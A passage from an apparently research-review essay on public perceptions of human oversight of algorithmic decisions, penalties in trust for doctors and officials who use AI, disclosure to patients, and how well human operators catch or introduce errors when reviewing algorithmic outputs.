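*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, how fair they found an algorithm that awards a qualification giving access to more work. These workers were closer to being the people affected by the decision than participants in most vignette experiments are. Having a human supervise each decision made no significant difference to how fair they thought the algorithm was.

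Yurrita's team had a similar result in an earlier experiment, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), in which a human supervised only the cases where the AI had low confidence. By contrast, Rosanna Nagtegaal's 2021 study of public employees found that combining a human with an algorithm could raise people's sense that the procedure was just, at least for simple tasks.

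Yurrita and colleagues distinguish between two roles for the human in these studies. Under "supervisory control", the software makes decisions and a human oversees them, while under "advisory control", a human evaluates the software's output before deciding.

| Experiment | Who gave the ratings | The human's role | Result compared with full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | Online workers, about a qualification for people like them | Supervised every decision | No significant difference in fairness |
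| Yurrita's team, 2023 | Members of the public, about a described case | Supervised low-confidence cases | No significant difference in fairness |
| Nagtegaal, 2021 | Public employees, about decisions by managers | Evaluated the output | Could seem more just for simple tasks |
| Yurrita and colleagues, 2025 | Members of the public, taking an owner's viewpoint | Evaluated the output and decided | Higher ability, benevolence and integrity |

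The pattern suggests that an operator who weighs the output reassures people more than one who only supervises. If a human looks only at low-confidence cases, an applicant whom the software rejects with high confidence never gets a human review. The participants who saw little value in that arrangement may have recognized this.

But four experiments on different subjects are weak evidence for this explanation. The two that found no difference measured fairness, while the 2025 study's main results concerned the decision-maker's qualities. Online workers judging a qualification may also have different preferences than people imagining a letter about a holiday flat. And a non-significant result doesn't establish that the effect is zero, so one study's significant result and another's null result may not differ much.

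A proper test would use one scenario and randomly assign people to full automation, a human who supervises, or a human who weighs the output. The important comparison would be between the last two groups. If the true difference were fairly small, say 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold would need about:

participants per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174

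That makes about 520 people across the three groups. A fourth group would be worth adding for arrangements like the one at DWP, where employees assess the request without knowing that a model referred it. These employees neither supervise the model nor weigh its output, and claimants might find that more reassuring or less.

### Why people might want a person involved

Software compares a case with a fixed set of features, and the person affected may think those features leave out the important fact. Six of the 21 holiday-rental interviewees said that AI systems could not take account of context or let owners argue their case. Eight thought that civil servants would be willing to understand the nuances of a situation. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge tested a version of this idea in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and found that people resisted medical AI partly because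 they expected it to neglect what was unique about them. Describing the AI's care as personalised reduced the resistance. Attention to individual circumstances therefore has more direct experimental support than the other reasons.

An official who notices that an owner missed a registration deadline while in hospital still needs the discretion to waive the penalty. Officials who deal directly with citizens often interpret a policy as they apply it, while an automated system sorts people by a threshold and leaves any correction until later. None of the experiments in the table varied how much discretion the human had. A researcher could do so by telling half the participants that the civil servant may make exceptions and the other half that the civil servant must follow the rules.

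People may want human discretion partly for selfish reasons. Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people prefer human decision-makers because they think humans are easier to persuade. One interviewee accepted that owners might lie to a civil servant but still wanted them to have "a chance to at least defend and argue". That chance benefits dishonest owners with a good story as well as honest ones. A preference for human involvement is therefore weak evidence that it makes decisions fairer, since people may be hoping for special treatment.

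A third possibility is that people want someone to talk to. Interviewees mentioned politeness, care and a willingness to explain. Yet in the experiment's scenario, the civil servant evaluated the output and decided whether to send a letter, without phoning the owner or inviting a reply. This lack of conversation may help explain why benevolence ratings stayed below the midpoint. In the 2023 experiment by Yurrita's team, the chance to appeal improved perceptions of fairness, while human oversight did not. People may care more about having a human who will listen to them than about having a human involved at all.

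People may also want somebody they can hold to account. An owner can demand an explanation from a named official or complain to that official's manager, but can do neither with software. This motive is plausible, but the holiday-rental experiment did not measure whether participants wanted someone to blame or to answer for mistakes. Its integrity scale comes closest, but a person can think an official principled without expecting that official to take responsibility. This motive also differs from the others because a claimant might want an accountable person precisely when they expect a bad decision.

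### What patients tell pollsters

Surveys show how widespread the preference is, although they are worse than experiments at showing what causes it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that asked 3,488 US adults whether AI should do each of eight healthcare tasks alone, with a final review by a human, or not at all. For translating for a patient, 52% accepted AI with human review, 26% accepted AI alone and 12% wanted no AI. So two thirds of those open to AI translation wanted a human to check it.

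Human review did not satisfy everyone. About 46% wanted AI to have no part in decisions on health insurance claims, and only 5% would let it make them alone. As with a benefits claim, the organisation that decides an insurance claim saves money by refusing it. People may doubt that a reviewer employed by the insurer would protect them, though the survey did not test this explanation.

Respondents also saw the options side by side and did not have to live with the drawbacks of their choice, so their answers show what they would prefer if human review had none. In practice, human review of a translation might mean a longer wait or a shorter appointment, and some of the 52% might accept unreviewed AI if they otherwise had to come back another day.

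*Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, November 2026) reported a Gallup survey in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. This appears to conflict with Pew's finding that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable.

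The wording may account for much of the gap. Gallup's condition gave the clinician the power to override the AI, whereas Pew asked about people's own doctor using AI without specifying which would prevail in a disagreement. People may also have compared the two scenarios with different alternatives. Someone thinking about decisions made by AI is likely to see a clinician's veto as an improvement, but someone thinking about their own doctor may see AI as an intrusion on care they already have. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Pew's online summary, Pasquini (2026) reports that 47% of Americans expect AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse and 10% expect it to make it better. The same person could therefore want a doctor to oversee an AI's decisions and still prefer that their own doctor not use AI.

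### When the person can change nothing

Participants in all of these studies have to accept the human's role without being able to check it. Aoki's title refers to the *assurance* that humans are still in the loop. An agency could give the same assurance about an official who approves 400 files a day without opening them, and nothing in the experiments suggests that claimants would trust it less.

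The null results partly answer this objection. If any mention of a human were enough to reassure people, the supervisors in the 2020 and 2023 experiments should have raised the ratings too. People seem to pay some attention to what the human does, and Gallup's respondents accepted AI decisions on the condition that a clinician could reverse them. But an agency that learns which description works best could replace "a caseworker monitors the system" with "a caseworker considers every recommendation and makes the final decision" without changing the caseworker's job.

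An experiment could measure how much of the reassurance depends on the caseworker's real influence. Every participant would read that a caseworker makes the final decision. One group would also learn that caseworkers spend ten minutes on each file and change 80 of every 1,000 recommendations. A second group would learn that they spend 20 seconds on each file and change one in 1,000. If both groups reported similar trust, most of the reassurance would come from simply being told that a caseworker decides. If the second group's trust fell to the level of full automation, the reassurance would depend on how much influence people knew the caseworker had.

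The second result would be better news for affected people, but only where agencies publish such figures. Even then, claimants would need to know how many of the software's mistakes caseworkers caught. DWP's claimants can't even find out how often staff disagree with the model.

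## Does using a machine lower trust in a professional?

In the holiday-rental study, people thought better of a civil servant who used software than of software deciding alone. Testing whether the software improved their opinion of the civil servant requires a different comparison, between the same professional with and without the tool. In studies that make this comparison with doctors, people often trust the doctor somewhat less when the doctor uses the tool. Both findings can be true, since people may prefer an unaided doctor to an aided one and still prefer either to a machine on its own.

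### The doctor who looks it up

The effect predates today's AI. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) asked students to imagine that they might have a broken ankle or, in another experiment, a blood clot in a deep vein. Each student read about a doctor who used no computer aid, an unspecified one, or one from a prestigious medical centre, then rated the visit on five criteria, the most important being the doctor's diagnostic ability. A third experiment described the same three kinds of doctor to 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. In all three experiments, participants thought the doctor with no aid had the highest diagnostic ability.

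The fourth experiment used 131 medical students in their third or fourth year. Some read about a doctor who followed the aid's recommendation, and others about one who rejected it and treated the patient more or less aggressively than it advised. Participants again rated the unaided doctor more highly than doctors who used the aid, including those who overruled it, so they weren't objecting only to doctors who follow a computer's advice.

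People seem to penalize doctors for using a computer rather than for seeking advice in general. *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, 2013) compared ratings of an unaided doctor, one who used a computer and one who asked an expert colleague for advice. Participants rated the unaided doctor significantly higher than the one who used a computer, but not significantly higher than the one who asked a colleague.

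In further experiments, the same researchers examined which people object most to a professional using a computer aid. Attitudes toward statistics made no difference. People with a stronger "internal locus of control", the belief that their health depends on their own actions, felt more positive about unaided care and more negative about care with a computer aid.

Comparing a diagnostic program with an expert colleague doesn't isolate the effect of using a machine, because patients know roughly what an expert is but few know how good a diagnostic program is. A version of the study that gave both the same published error rate would better test whether people object to machines as such.

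### Advertising the AI

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors, of the kind that might appear on social media or a billboard. One group's advertisement said nothing about AI. The others said that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5, with these average results:

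| Rating | AI not mentioned | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every AI figure is significantly lower than the figure in the first column, but the differences are fairly small. Cohen's d ranges from 0.16, for the competence of a doctor who uses AI for administration, to 0.41, for willingness to book with one who uses it for treatment. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the treatment advertisement would be less willing to book than one who saw the plain advertisement about 61% of the time. For the smallest effect, a random person who saw the administration advertisement would give the lower competence rating about 55% of the time.

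Participants thought a doctor who used AI for administration was less competent, even though software that schedules appointments has no bearing on whether a doctor can recognise pneumonia. Their ratings of the three AI doctors didn't differ significantly, which suggests that they were reacting more to the mention of AI than to what the doctor did with it.

Participants may also have been reacting to the advertisement itself. People may suspect that a practice is cutting costs when its doctor advertises office software. The experiment did not include an advertisement that promoted a new booking system without calling it AI, so it could not show how much of the penalty was due to AI.

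Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found a much larger penalty. In June 2024 they asked 1,762 US adults about "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise. The description either didn't mention AI, said the doctor didn't use it, or said the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" moderately or extensively. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to see Doctor M was 0.63 when the description said the doctor didn't use AI, 0.50 when it didn't mention AI, 0.34 for moderate use and 0.30 for extensive use.

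The main analysis combined the two groups without AI use and compared them with the two groups with it. This makes the penalty look bigger, because it credits the doctor who mentions nothing with some of the bonus for renouncing AI. A closer match to the advertisement study is moderate use against no mention, divided by the standard deviation of the whole sample:

(0.50 − 0.34) / 0.28 ≈ 0.57

That effect is still larger than the one Reis and colleagues found for diagnosis (d = 0.40). A likely reason is the mention of ChatGPT, since patients may think less of a doctor who consults a chatbot they could use at home than of one who uses a specialised medical tool.

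### A null result from Utrecht

In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues (2024) found that a doctor's use of AI had no significant overall effect on trust in the doctor. In April 2019, they surveyed 398 current or former patients of a Dutch university hospital. Some imagined being the parents of a baby in intensive care with possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and others imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. In both scenarios, the doctor recommended a treatment either alone or with the support of an AI system.

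In the arthritis case, the system made no difference to the doctor's perceived competence, integrity or benevolence. In the baby's case, the median rating fell from 5.8 to 5.6 out of 7 for competence and from 6.3 to 6.0 for integrity, but chance could explain both drops.

How much reassurance should a hospital take from this? The two groups in the baby's case had 93 and 92 members. With groups of that size, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about:

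d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / 92) ≈ 0.41

This equals the largest effect in the advertisement study, so the Dutch result is compatible with a penalty of the size Reis and colleagues found.

In the baby's case, women rated the doctor lower when the doctor used the system. Their median competence rating was 6.0 for the unaided doctor and 5.4 for the aided one, and their median integrity ratings were 6.5 and 5.8. Men's ratings showed no significant difference, though their median competence rating was higher for the aided doctor. Zondag and colleagues suggest that women may be more averse to risk and more aware of gender bias in AI.

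These explanations may be premature. Only 94 women read the baby's case. The researchers also checked whether five characteristics, including age and education, changed the effect of the system. If they checked each against three kinds of trust in two cases, they made 30 comparisons, which would produce one or two "significant" results by chance. Chen and Cui had over four times as many participants and found similar aversion among men and women.

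### What the tool does and when the doctor looks at it

All of these studies treat "using AI" as more or less one thing. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany that distinguished between types and timings of AI support. Participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor, including a diabetes screening and an emergency with a detached retina.

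In the first experiment, with 489 participants, the doctor examined retinal images without AI, with software that highlighted features, or with software that also suggested a diagnosis. Trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Only the suggested diagnosis lowered trust significantly.

The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied when doctors saw the software's output. Some looked at it together with the images, while others saw it only after they had examined the images and given their own assessment.

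| What the doctor used | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighting, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighting, seen afterwards | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen afterwards | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Judging first raised trust in the doctor by 0.48 points when the software suggested a diagnosis, but by only 0.03 points when it highlighted features, a significant difference (p = 0.007). Doctors who judged first and then saw a suggested diagnosis were trusted no less than doctors without AI. Doctors with highlighting software were trusted significantly more than unaided doctors, whichever order they worked in. This is a rare case of a tool raising trust in its user, though the effect didn't appear in the first experiment.

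Willingness to follow the advice changed less. In the first experiment, it didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. In the second, people were less willing to follow a doctor who saw the suggested diagnosis straight away than to follow either doctor who used highlighting software. The difference from the unaided doctor wasn't significant.

Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every imagined visit ended with a worrying result that called for action. Following the advice was the cautious choice, regardless of how the doctor had reached it. Neither experiment included a visit in which the doctor looked at the software's output and told the patient to go home and do nothing, which is advice that requires more trust to follow.

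The difference in stakes may also explain why willingness to book fell so clearly in the advertisement study. People can safely ignore an advertisement because another doctor is probably available, but ignoring a warning about a detached retina could leave them blind in that eye. Distrust of AI may therefore affect which doctor people choose more than whether they follow the doctor's advice.

The German participants were about 25 years old on average, and around 70% were women. Most were employees studying part-time, so they were not typical eye patients. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 189 of the 850 respondents for misremembering how the doctor had used AI. Including them barely changed the results, but real patients may be no better at noticing the order in which a doctor looks at things.

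### Why the tool counts against its user

The advertisement study suggests that doubts about a professional's ability are not the main reason that using a tool lowers trust. If they were, competence should have fallen most. For the doctor who used AI for diagnosis, the effect on competence was 0.22, compared with 0.30 for trustworthiness and 0.40 for willingness to book. For the doctor who used it for administration, competence fell least of all the ratings. Some of the doctors whom Zondag and colleagues consulted before their study did fear looking less able, saying that they might come across as "being dependent on such an application".

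Patients may instead fear that the doctor will rely on the tool too much. Many of the German participants wrote about this, and one imagined a stressed doctor passing on the AI's recommendation just to "get through the work". The results of the second experiment fit this fear well, since a suggested diagnosis can sway a doctor who hasn't yet formed a view, while the doctor still has to interpret highlighted features.

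However, a doctor who names a diagnosis before looking at the software also shows skill, so the same results partly support the explanation based on ability. Over-reliance also doesn't easily explain the 2007 study, in which medical students rated even the doctors who rejected the aid's advice below the unaided doctor. The students may have thought those doctors reckless, which would be a separate objection.

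A third explanation is that people expect a doctor who uses AI to neglect what is unique about them, as Longoni and colleagues found they expect of medical AI itself. The German participants rated how far they agreed that the provider would overlook their circumstances. In the second experiment, agreement averaged 2.93 out of 7 for the unaided doctor and 3.46 for the doctor who saw a suggested diagnosis straight away. Both figures are below the midpoint, so the typical participant still expected individual attention. But participants extended some of their suspicion of the software to the doctor, who could see and question the patient just as before.

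Of the three explanations, fear of overreliance probably explains the most about diagnostic tools, because it accounts for the effects of both software type and the order of work. None of the three explains the penalty for using administrative AI. Reis and colleagues mention other worries that might, including data protection, higher costs and less contact with the doctor.

### Teachers, officials and judges

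The penalty also appears outside medicine. König and Arnesen, in *How government uses of artificial intelligence affect the perceived warmth and competence*, surveyed 4,569 people in Norway about a teacher who used AI to help assess students and a public servant who used it to allocate funds among schools. AI use made public servants seem less warm and less competent. A caseworker who uses a fraud model might get a similar reaction, although stopping someone's payment is harsher than assessing students or allocating funds.

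*How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens' Expectations*, which also draws on Norwegian survey experiments, reports that citizens sometimes wanted officials who use AI to be more like themselves and tended to care less about the officials' technical expertise. This makes sense if people expect expertise from the software and understanding from the official. But the preference is a problem if the official is also supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

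Six in ten US federal judges said they use generative AI in their work, according to a study described in PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026). The evidence on how the public sees this is mixed. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review, cites a study in which people trusted judges most when they relied on their own expertise and less when they had AI assistance.

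By contrast, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) reports an experiment in which people thought decisions by a human with AI were about as fair as decisions by a human alone. If its 264 participants were split evenly between human, AI and combined decisions, each group had 88 people, so the experiment could also have been too small to detect a penalty the size of those in the advertisement study.

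The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes an experiment in which participants read about a court that relied on legal research by either an AI or a human, and then rated the legitimacy of the court's decision. The ratings did not differ overall, though there was a small bias against the AI in a scenario about a rule against sleeping in a station.

This seems to conflict with Shaffer and colleagues' finding that consulting a human harms a doctor's reputation less than consulting a computer does. The adviser's status may explain the difference. The doctor in that study consulted an expert colleague, while a judge's law clerk is a junior whose work the judge should check anyway. People may accept AI more readily as a replacement for an assistant than for an expert.

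### Doctors whom patients already know

Almost all the professionals in these studies are strangers to the participants. Schaffernak and colleagues deliberately set the visits in a new clinic or while the regular doctor was away, so that feelings about real doctors wouldn't affect the results. When people know almost nothing else about a doctor, one sentence about AI can strongly affect how much they trust that doctor.

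People seem less concerned when they discuss their own doctors. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, ran online focus groups with 42 US patients in late 2022. Participants generally said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI. One credited "the trust that has been built up over the years". Others said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology. Most wouldn't hold it against a doctor who disagreed with the AI, although some would want reassurance or a second opinion.

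The 42 participants were volunteers from a research registry, and 34 had at least a bachelor's degree. People can also be wrong about how they would react. Still, what they said is plausible, because someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years has good reason not to change their opinion of that doctor over one new program. If they are right, the penalty falls mainly on professionals whom people have just met or will see only once, such as a hospital specialist or a benefits caseworker.

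It is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes familiar. Chen and Cui found a smaller penalty among people who often used AI themselves. The penalty seemed larger among people who said they knew a lot about AI, but that result wasn't statistically significant. National polling gives little reason to expect a steady decline. Yam and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans under 30 who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, the share who expect it to improve patients' health rose by eight points to 42%. These questions concern AI in medicine generally, and a young person who expects it to worsen patients' health might still trust a particular doctor to use it well.

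### Whether to tell the patient

Patients can trust a doctor less for using a tool only if they know about it, and most want to know. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that their healthcare provider tells them about any use of AI in their care. About 81% want to be told about AI that analyses scans or makes a diagnosis, 72% about AI that takes notes during an appointment, and 56% about AI that schedules appointments.

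In Verasight's November 2025 poll of 1,000 US adults, *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare*, 54% wanted their healthcare system to ask permission each time before using AI for clinical purposes. Another 32% wanted only to be notified, and 14% wanted neither.

Few patients seem to get this information. In the survey by Yam and colleagues, 16% said that a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said that none had and 46% weren't sure. Yet 72% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey reported at least one use of AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a doctor who reads AI summaries of research may never use AI on a particular patient's case. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many patients don't know when AI has been used in their care.

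Doctors have an incentive not to disclose that they use AI. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues and by Chen and Cui, a doctor who admitted using AI did worse than one who said nothing. In Chen and Cui's experiments, a doctor who renounced AI did best of all. Someone defending silence could also argue that disclosure might frighten patients into avoiding a good doctor or refusing treatment they need, even though the tool made the diagnosis more accurate.

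This argument has some force when the tool is good and the patient's fear is mistaken, but it depends on doctors being able to tell when that is so. Keeping patients unaware of the tool also produces trust that fails Baier's test, because it would not last if they learned what it was based on. And patients who don't know about a tool can't ask how often it errs, or mention an old injury that might have affected its result.

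Disclosing AI use may also lower trust less in practice than it did in the experiments. The doctor who advertised AI was compared with one whose advertisement didn't mention it, and readers may have assumed that the second doctor didn't use it. If every doctor had to disclose AI use, those who used it could no longer appear not to by leaving it out, and disclosure would do less to set a doctor apart. No participants in these studies later learned that a doctor had kept quiet about using AI, so the studies can't show whether disclosure lowers trust less than being found out does.

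The effect on trust probably depends a lot on what the doctor says. A doctor who says only "We use AI" leaves patients to guess how. Even among those who told Yam and colleagues that a provider had used AI in their care, only 22% said they understood extremely or very well how it had been used. The patients in the focus groups wanted to know how accurate a tool was, whether its developers had tested it on people like them, and whether their care team had reviewed its results.

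In the German experiments, participants trusted a doctor who made a diagnosis before consulting the software about as much as one who didn't use AI. This suggests a more useful sentence for doctors to say to patients: "I've examined your scan and I think it's glaucoma, and now I'll compare that with what the software suggests." To say this truthfully, a doctor has to read every scan unaided first, which takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save. A busy clinic could print the same sentence in a leaflet but let its doctors look at the software first.

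## Does the operator's expertise deserve the trust?

Patients who trust a doctor to use diagnostic software count on the doctor to notice when the software is wrong, and claimants count on caseworkers in the same way. Researchers can test whether operators catch these errors when they can establish which outputs were wrong, and operators often do worse than the people who depend on them would hope.

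### Errors caught and correct results spoiled

An operator improves a system's results by correcting its errors and worsens them by overriding its correct outputs. How well an operator works as a check therefore depends on the share of the system's errors they catch and the share of its correct outputs they override.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A caseworker reviews all 1,000, catches 40% of the errors and overrides 3% of the correct answers:

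errors the caseworker misses = 50 × 0.60 = 30

correct answers the caseworker spoils = 950 × 0.03 = 28.5

errors after the review = 30 + 28.5 = 58.5

The review raised the number of errors from 50 to about 58. The caseworker doesn't look incompetent, because they found 20 mistakes and left 97% of the correct answers alone. But the system produced 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so overriding even 3% of the correct answers added more errors than the caseworker fixed.

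More generally, let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors caught and f the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden. The error rate after the review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if the operator catches more errors than they create:

ec > (1 − e)f, or f < c × e / (1 − e)

For an operator who catches 40% of errors, the highest tolerable rate of false overrides falls quickly as the system improves:

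| System's error rate | Highest tolerable false-override rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

If the system has a 1% error rate, it makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and the caseworker catches four of them. Review then adds errors overall if the caseworker wrongly changes more than four of the 990 correct answers. Even for a caseworker who caught all ten errors, the limit would be ten. Better systems therefore leave less room for useful correction, and a caseworker whose review helped last year may do harm after an upgrade, even if they review cases as well as before.

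Put more simply, review reduces errors in yes-or-no cases only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 20 of about 48 were right. An agency could check this by re-examining only the cases in which its staff disagreed with the system, though it would not find the errors that staff missed.

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but some are often worse than others. Suppose the system's mistakes are all wrongly stopped payments, the caseworker's are all payments to fraudsters, and the agency considers a wrongful stop twice as bad. The 20 errors the caseworker catches then count as 40, which is more than the 28.5 the caseworker creates, so the review is worth having even though it makes the decisions less accurate.

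A caseworker who becomes less suspicious of the system will make fewer false overrides, but will usually catch fewer errors too. To reduce false overrides without missing more errors, they need to be able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Someone who overrides at random catches errors and spoils correct answers at the same rate, which helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

### Judges and risk scores

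The best test of operators in court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail, which the judge saw only in randomly selected cases.

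The judge did not simply approve the tool's recommendations. In a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the judge departed from the recommendation in 232 (24%) of the 948 cases in which it was available. In 162 of those 232, the judge was more lenient than the tool. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge's decisions differed from it in 30% of cases, so seeing it changed some decisions.

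It is harder to tell whether those changes were improvements, because when a judge requires bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released without it. Randomisation helps because it should give both groups about the same share of people who would have committed no new crime. If the judge released fewer of these people without bail in one group, the judge must have required unnecessary bail from more people in that group. The researchers can therefore compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

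The recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's errors, and a separate analysis of the overrides gave no sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly.

However, following the tool in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail. If the outcome is any new crime, the judge alone is preferable to the tool alone when an unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as releasing someone whom the police then arrest again. For a new violent crime, the threshold in the longer version is 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data don't show which is preferable, and they didn't favour the tool at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Defendants in Dane County therefore had some reason to prefer the judge to the tool, but because of the judge's own assessment of cases, not any skill at using the recommendation. The results are interim and come from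 a single county.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found worse performance among a different set of bail judges. When they overrode an algorithm, 90% of these judges did worse than it would have, and most made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The two studies may disagree partly because the tools differ. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in 35% of the cases where the judge saw its output, and the judge required it in 26%. A formula that is too strict gives a judge many chances to improve on it, so the same judge could look better when compared with a poor tool than with a good one.

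Older laboratory evidence fits this explanation. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### Admissions officers who were hard to sway

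Most of those experiments used short tasks with artificial stakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run inside the admissions process of a selective US university, with 19,545 real applications. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each file, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission.

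Deliberately showing officers a misleading score would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which one's score to show. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Comparing applicants in that group whose officers saw the higher score with those whose officers saw the lower one shows how much the score itself mattered.

Which score the officers saw mattered little, if at all. The university admitted about 4.4% of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the study can't rule out an effect of about one percentage point. When only 4% of applicants get in, one extra point would make an applicant 25% more likely to be admitted, which is a large effect for a choice between two equally good models.

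Being hard to sway also doesn't mean an officer is good at catching errors. Admissions have no agreed right answer, so we can't calculate either of the two rates. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the officers might have considered the score and sensibly discounted small differences, or might have paid it little attention. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but this doesn't show that officers used it, because the models were built to predict officers' decisions. An officer who ignores the score protects applicants from its mistakes but also loses any useful information it offers.

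The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and experienced staff read the essays and references themselves. Their position was very different from that of a caseworker who receives a fraud flag and has seven minutes to review the file.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output too readily, can lead operators to act on a false alarm or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Sánchez (2026) describes evidence of both in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. People reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice misled even physicians who had received training in AI.

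Recruiters can also follow an algorithm's bad advice. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, gave 694 professionals who screen job applications a job advertisement and two invented CVs, only one of which suited the job. Some participants also received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants said they trusted the human expert more, yet when the algorithm recommended the wrong candidate, they favoured that candidate over the suitable one. Operators' stated trust in a system is therefore a poor guide to how far they will follow it.

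In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether operators at least catch the worst errors. The 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Each participant saw a short profile of the pupil and chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

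Participants who could adjust the estimates did so 63% of the time and made them slightly worse. Their predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't make changes. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 points and 64% of the others, and their adjustments to the less accurate estimates were smaller.

The participants' task may have made this result likely. The model made large errors when pupils did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and participants saw only those profiles, which didn't mark these cases as unusual. The experiment is good evidence that people can't correct a model when they have the same information as the model and no special expertise. It is weaker evidence about a radiologist who can examine the patient or a caseworker who can phone the landlord.

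Agreement rates from real workplaces can show how much correction by operators is possible. Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictive value is only 18%. If that value refers to reoffending, about four in five of the inmates RisCanvi marks as high-risk don't reoffend.

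That agreement rate may not reflect poor judgment by staff, because the system may be right about most of the inmates it rates as low-risk. But it limits how many of the system's errors staff could be catching. If the system were wrong about 10% of inmates, staff who overrode it in 3.2% of cases could catch at most 32% of its errors, and only if every override was right. The same calculation works for any agency whose override rate and system error rate are known.

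### Why operators defer, and why they interfere

The design of the task can encourage deference. RisCanvi's users validate or modify the system's assessment without first recording their own judgement, so its output becomes their starting point. Sele and Chugunova's participants also found the recommended number already filled in, though most changed it.

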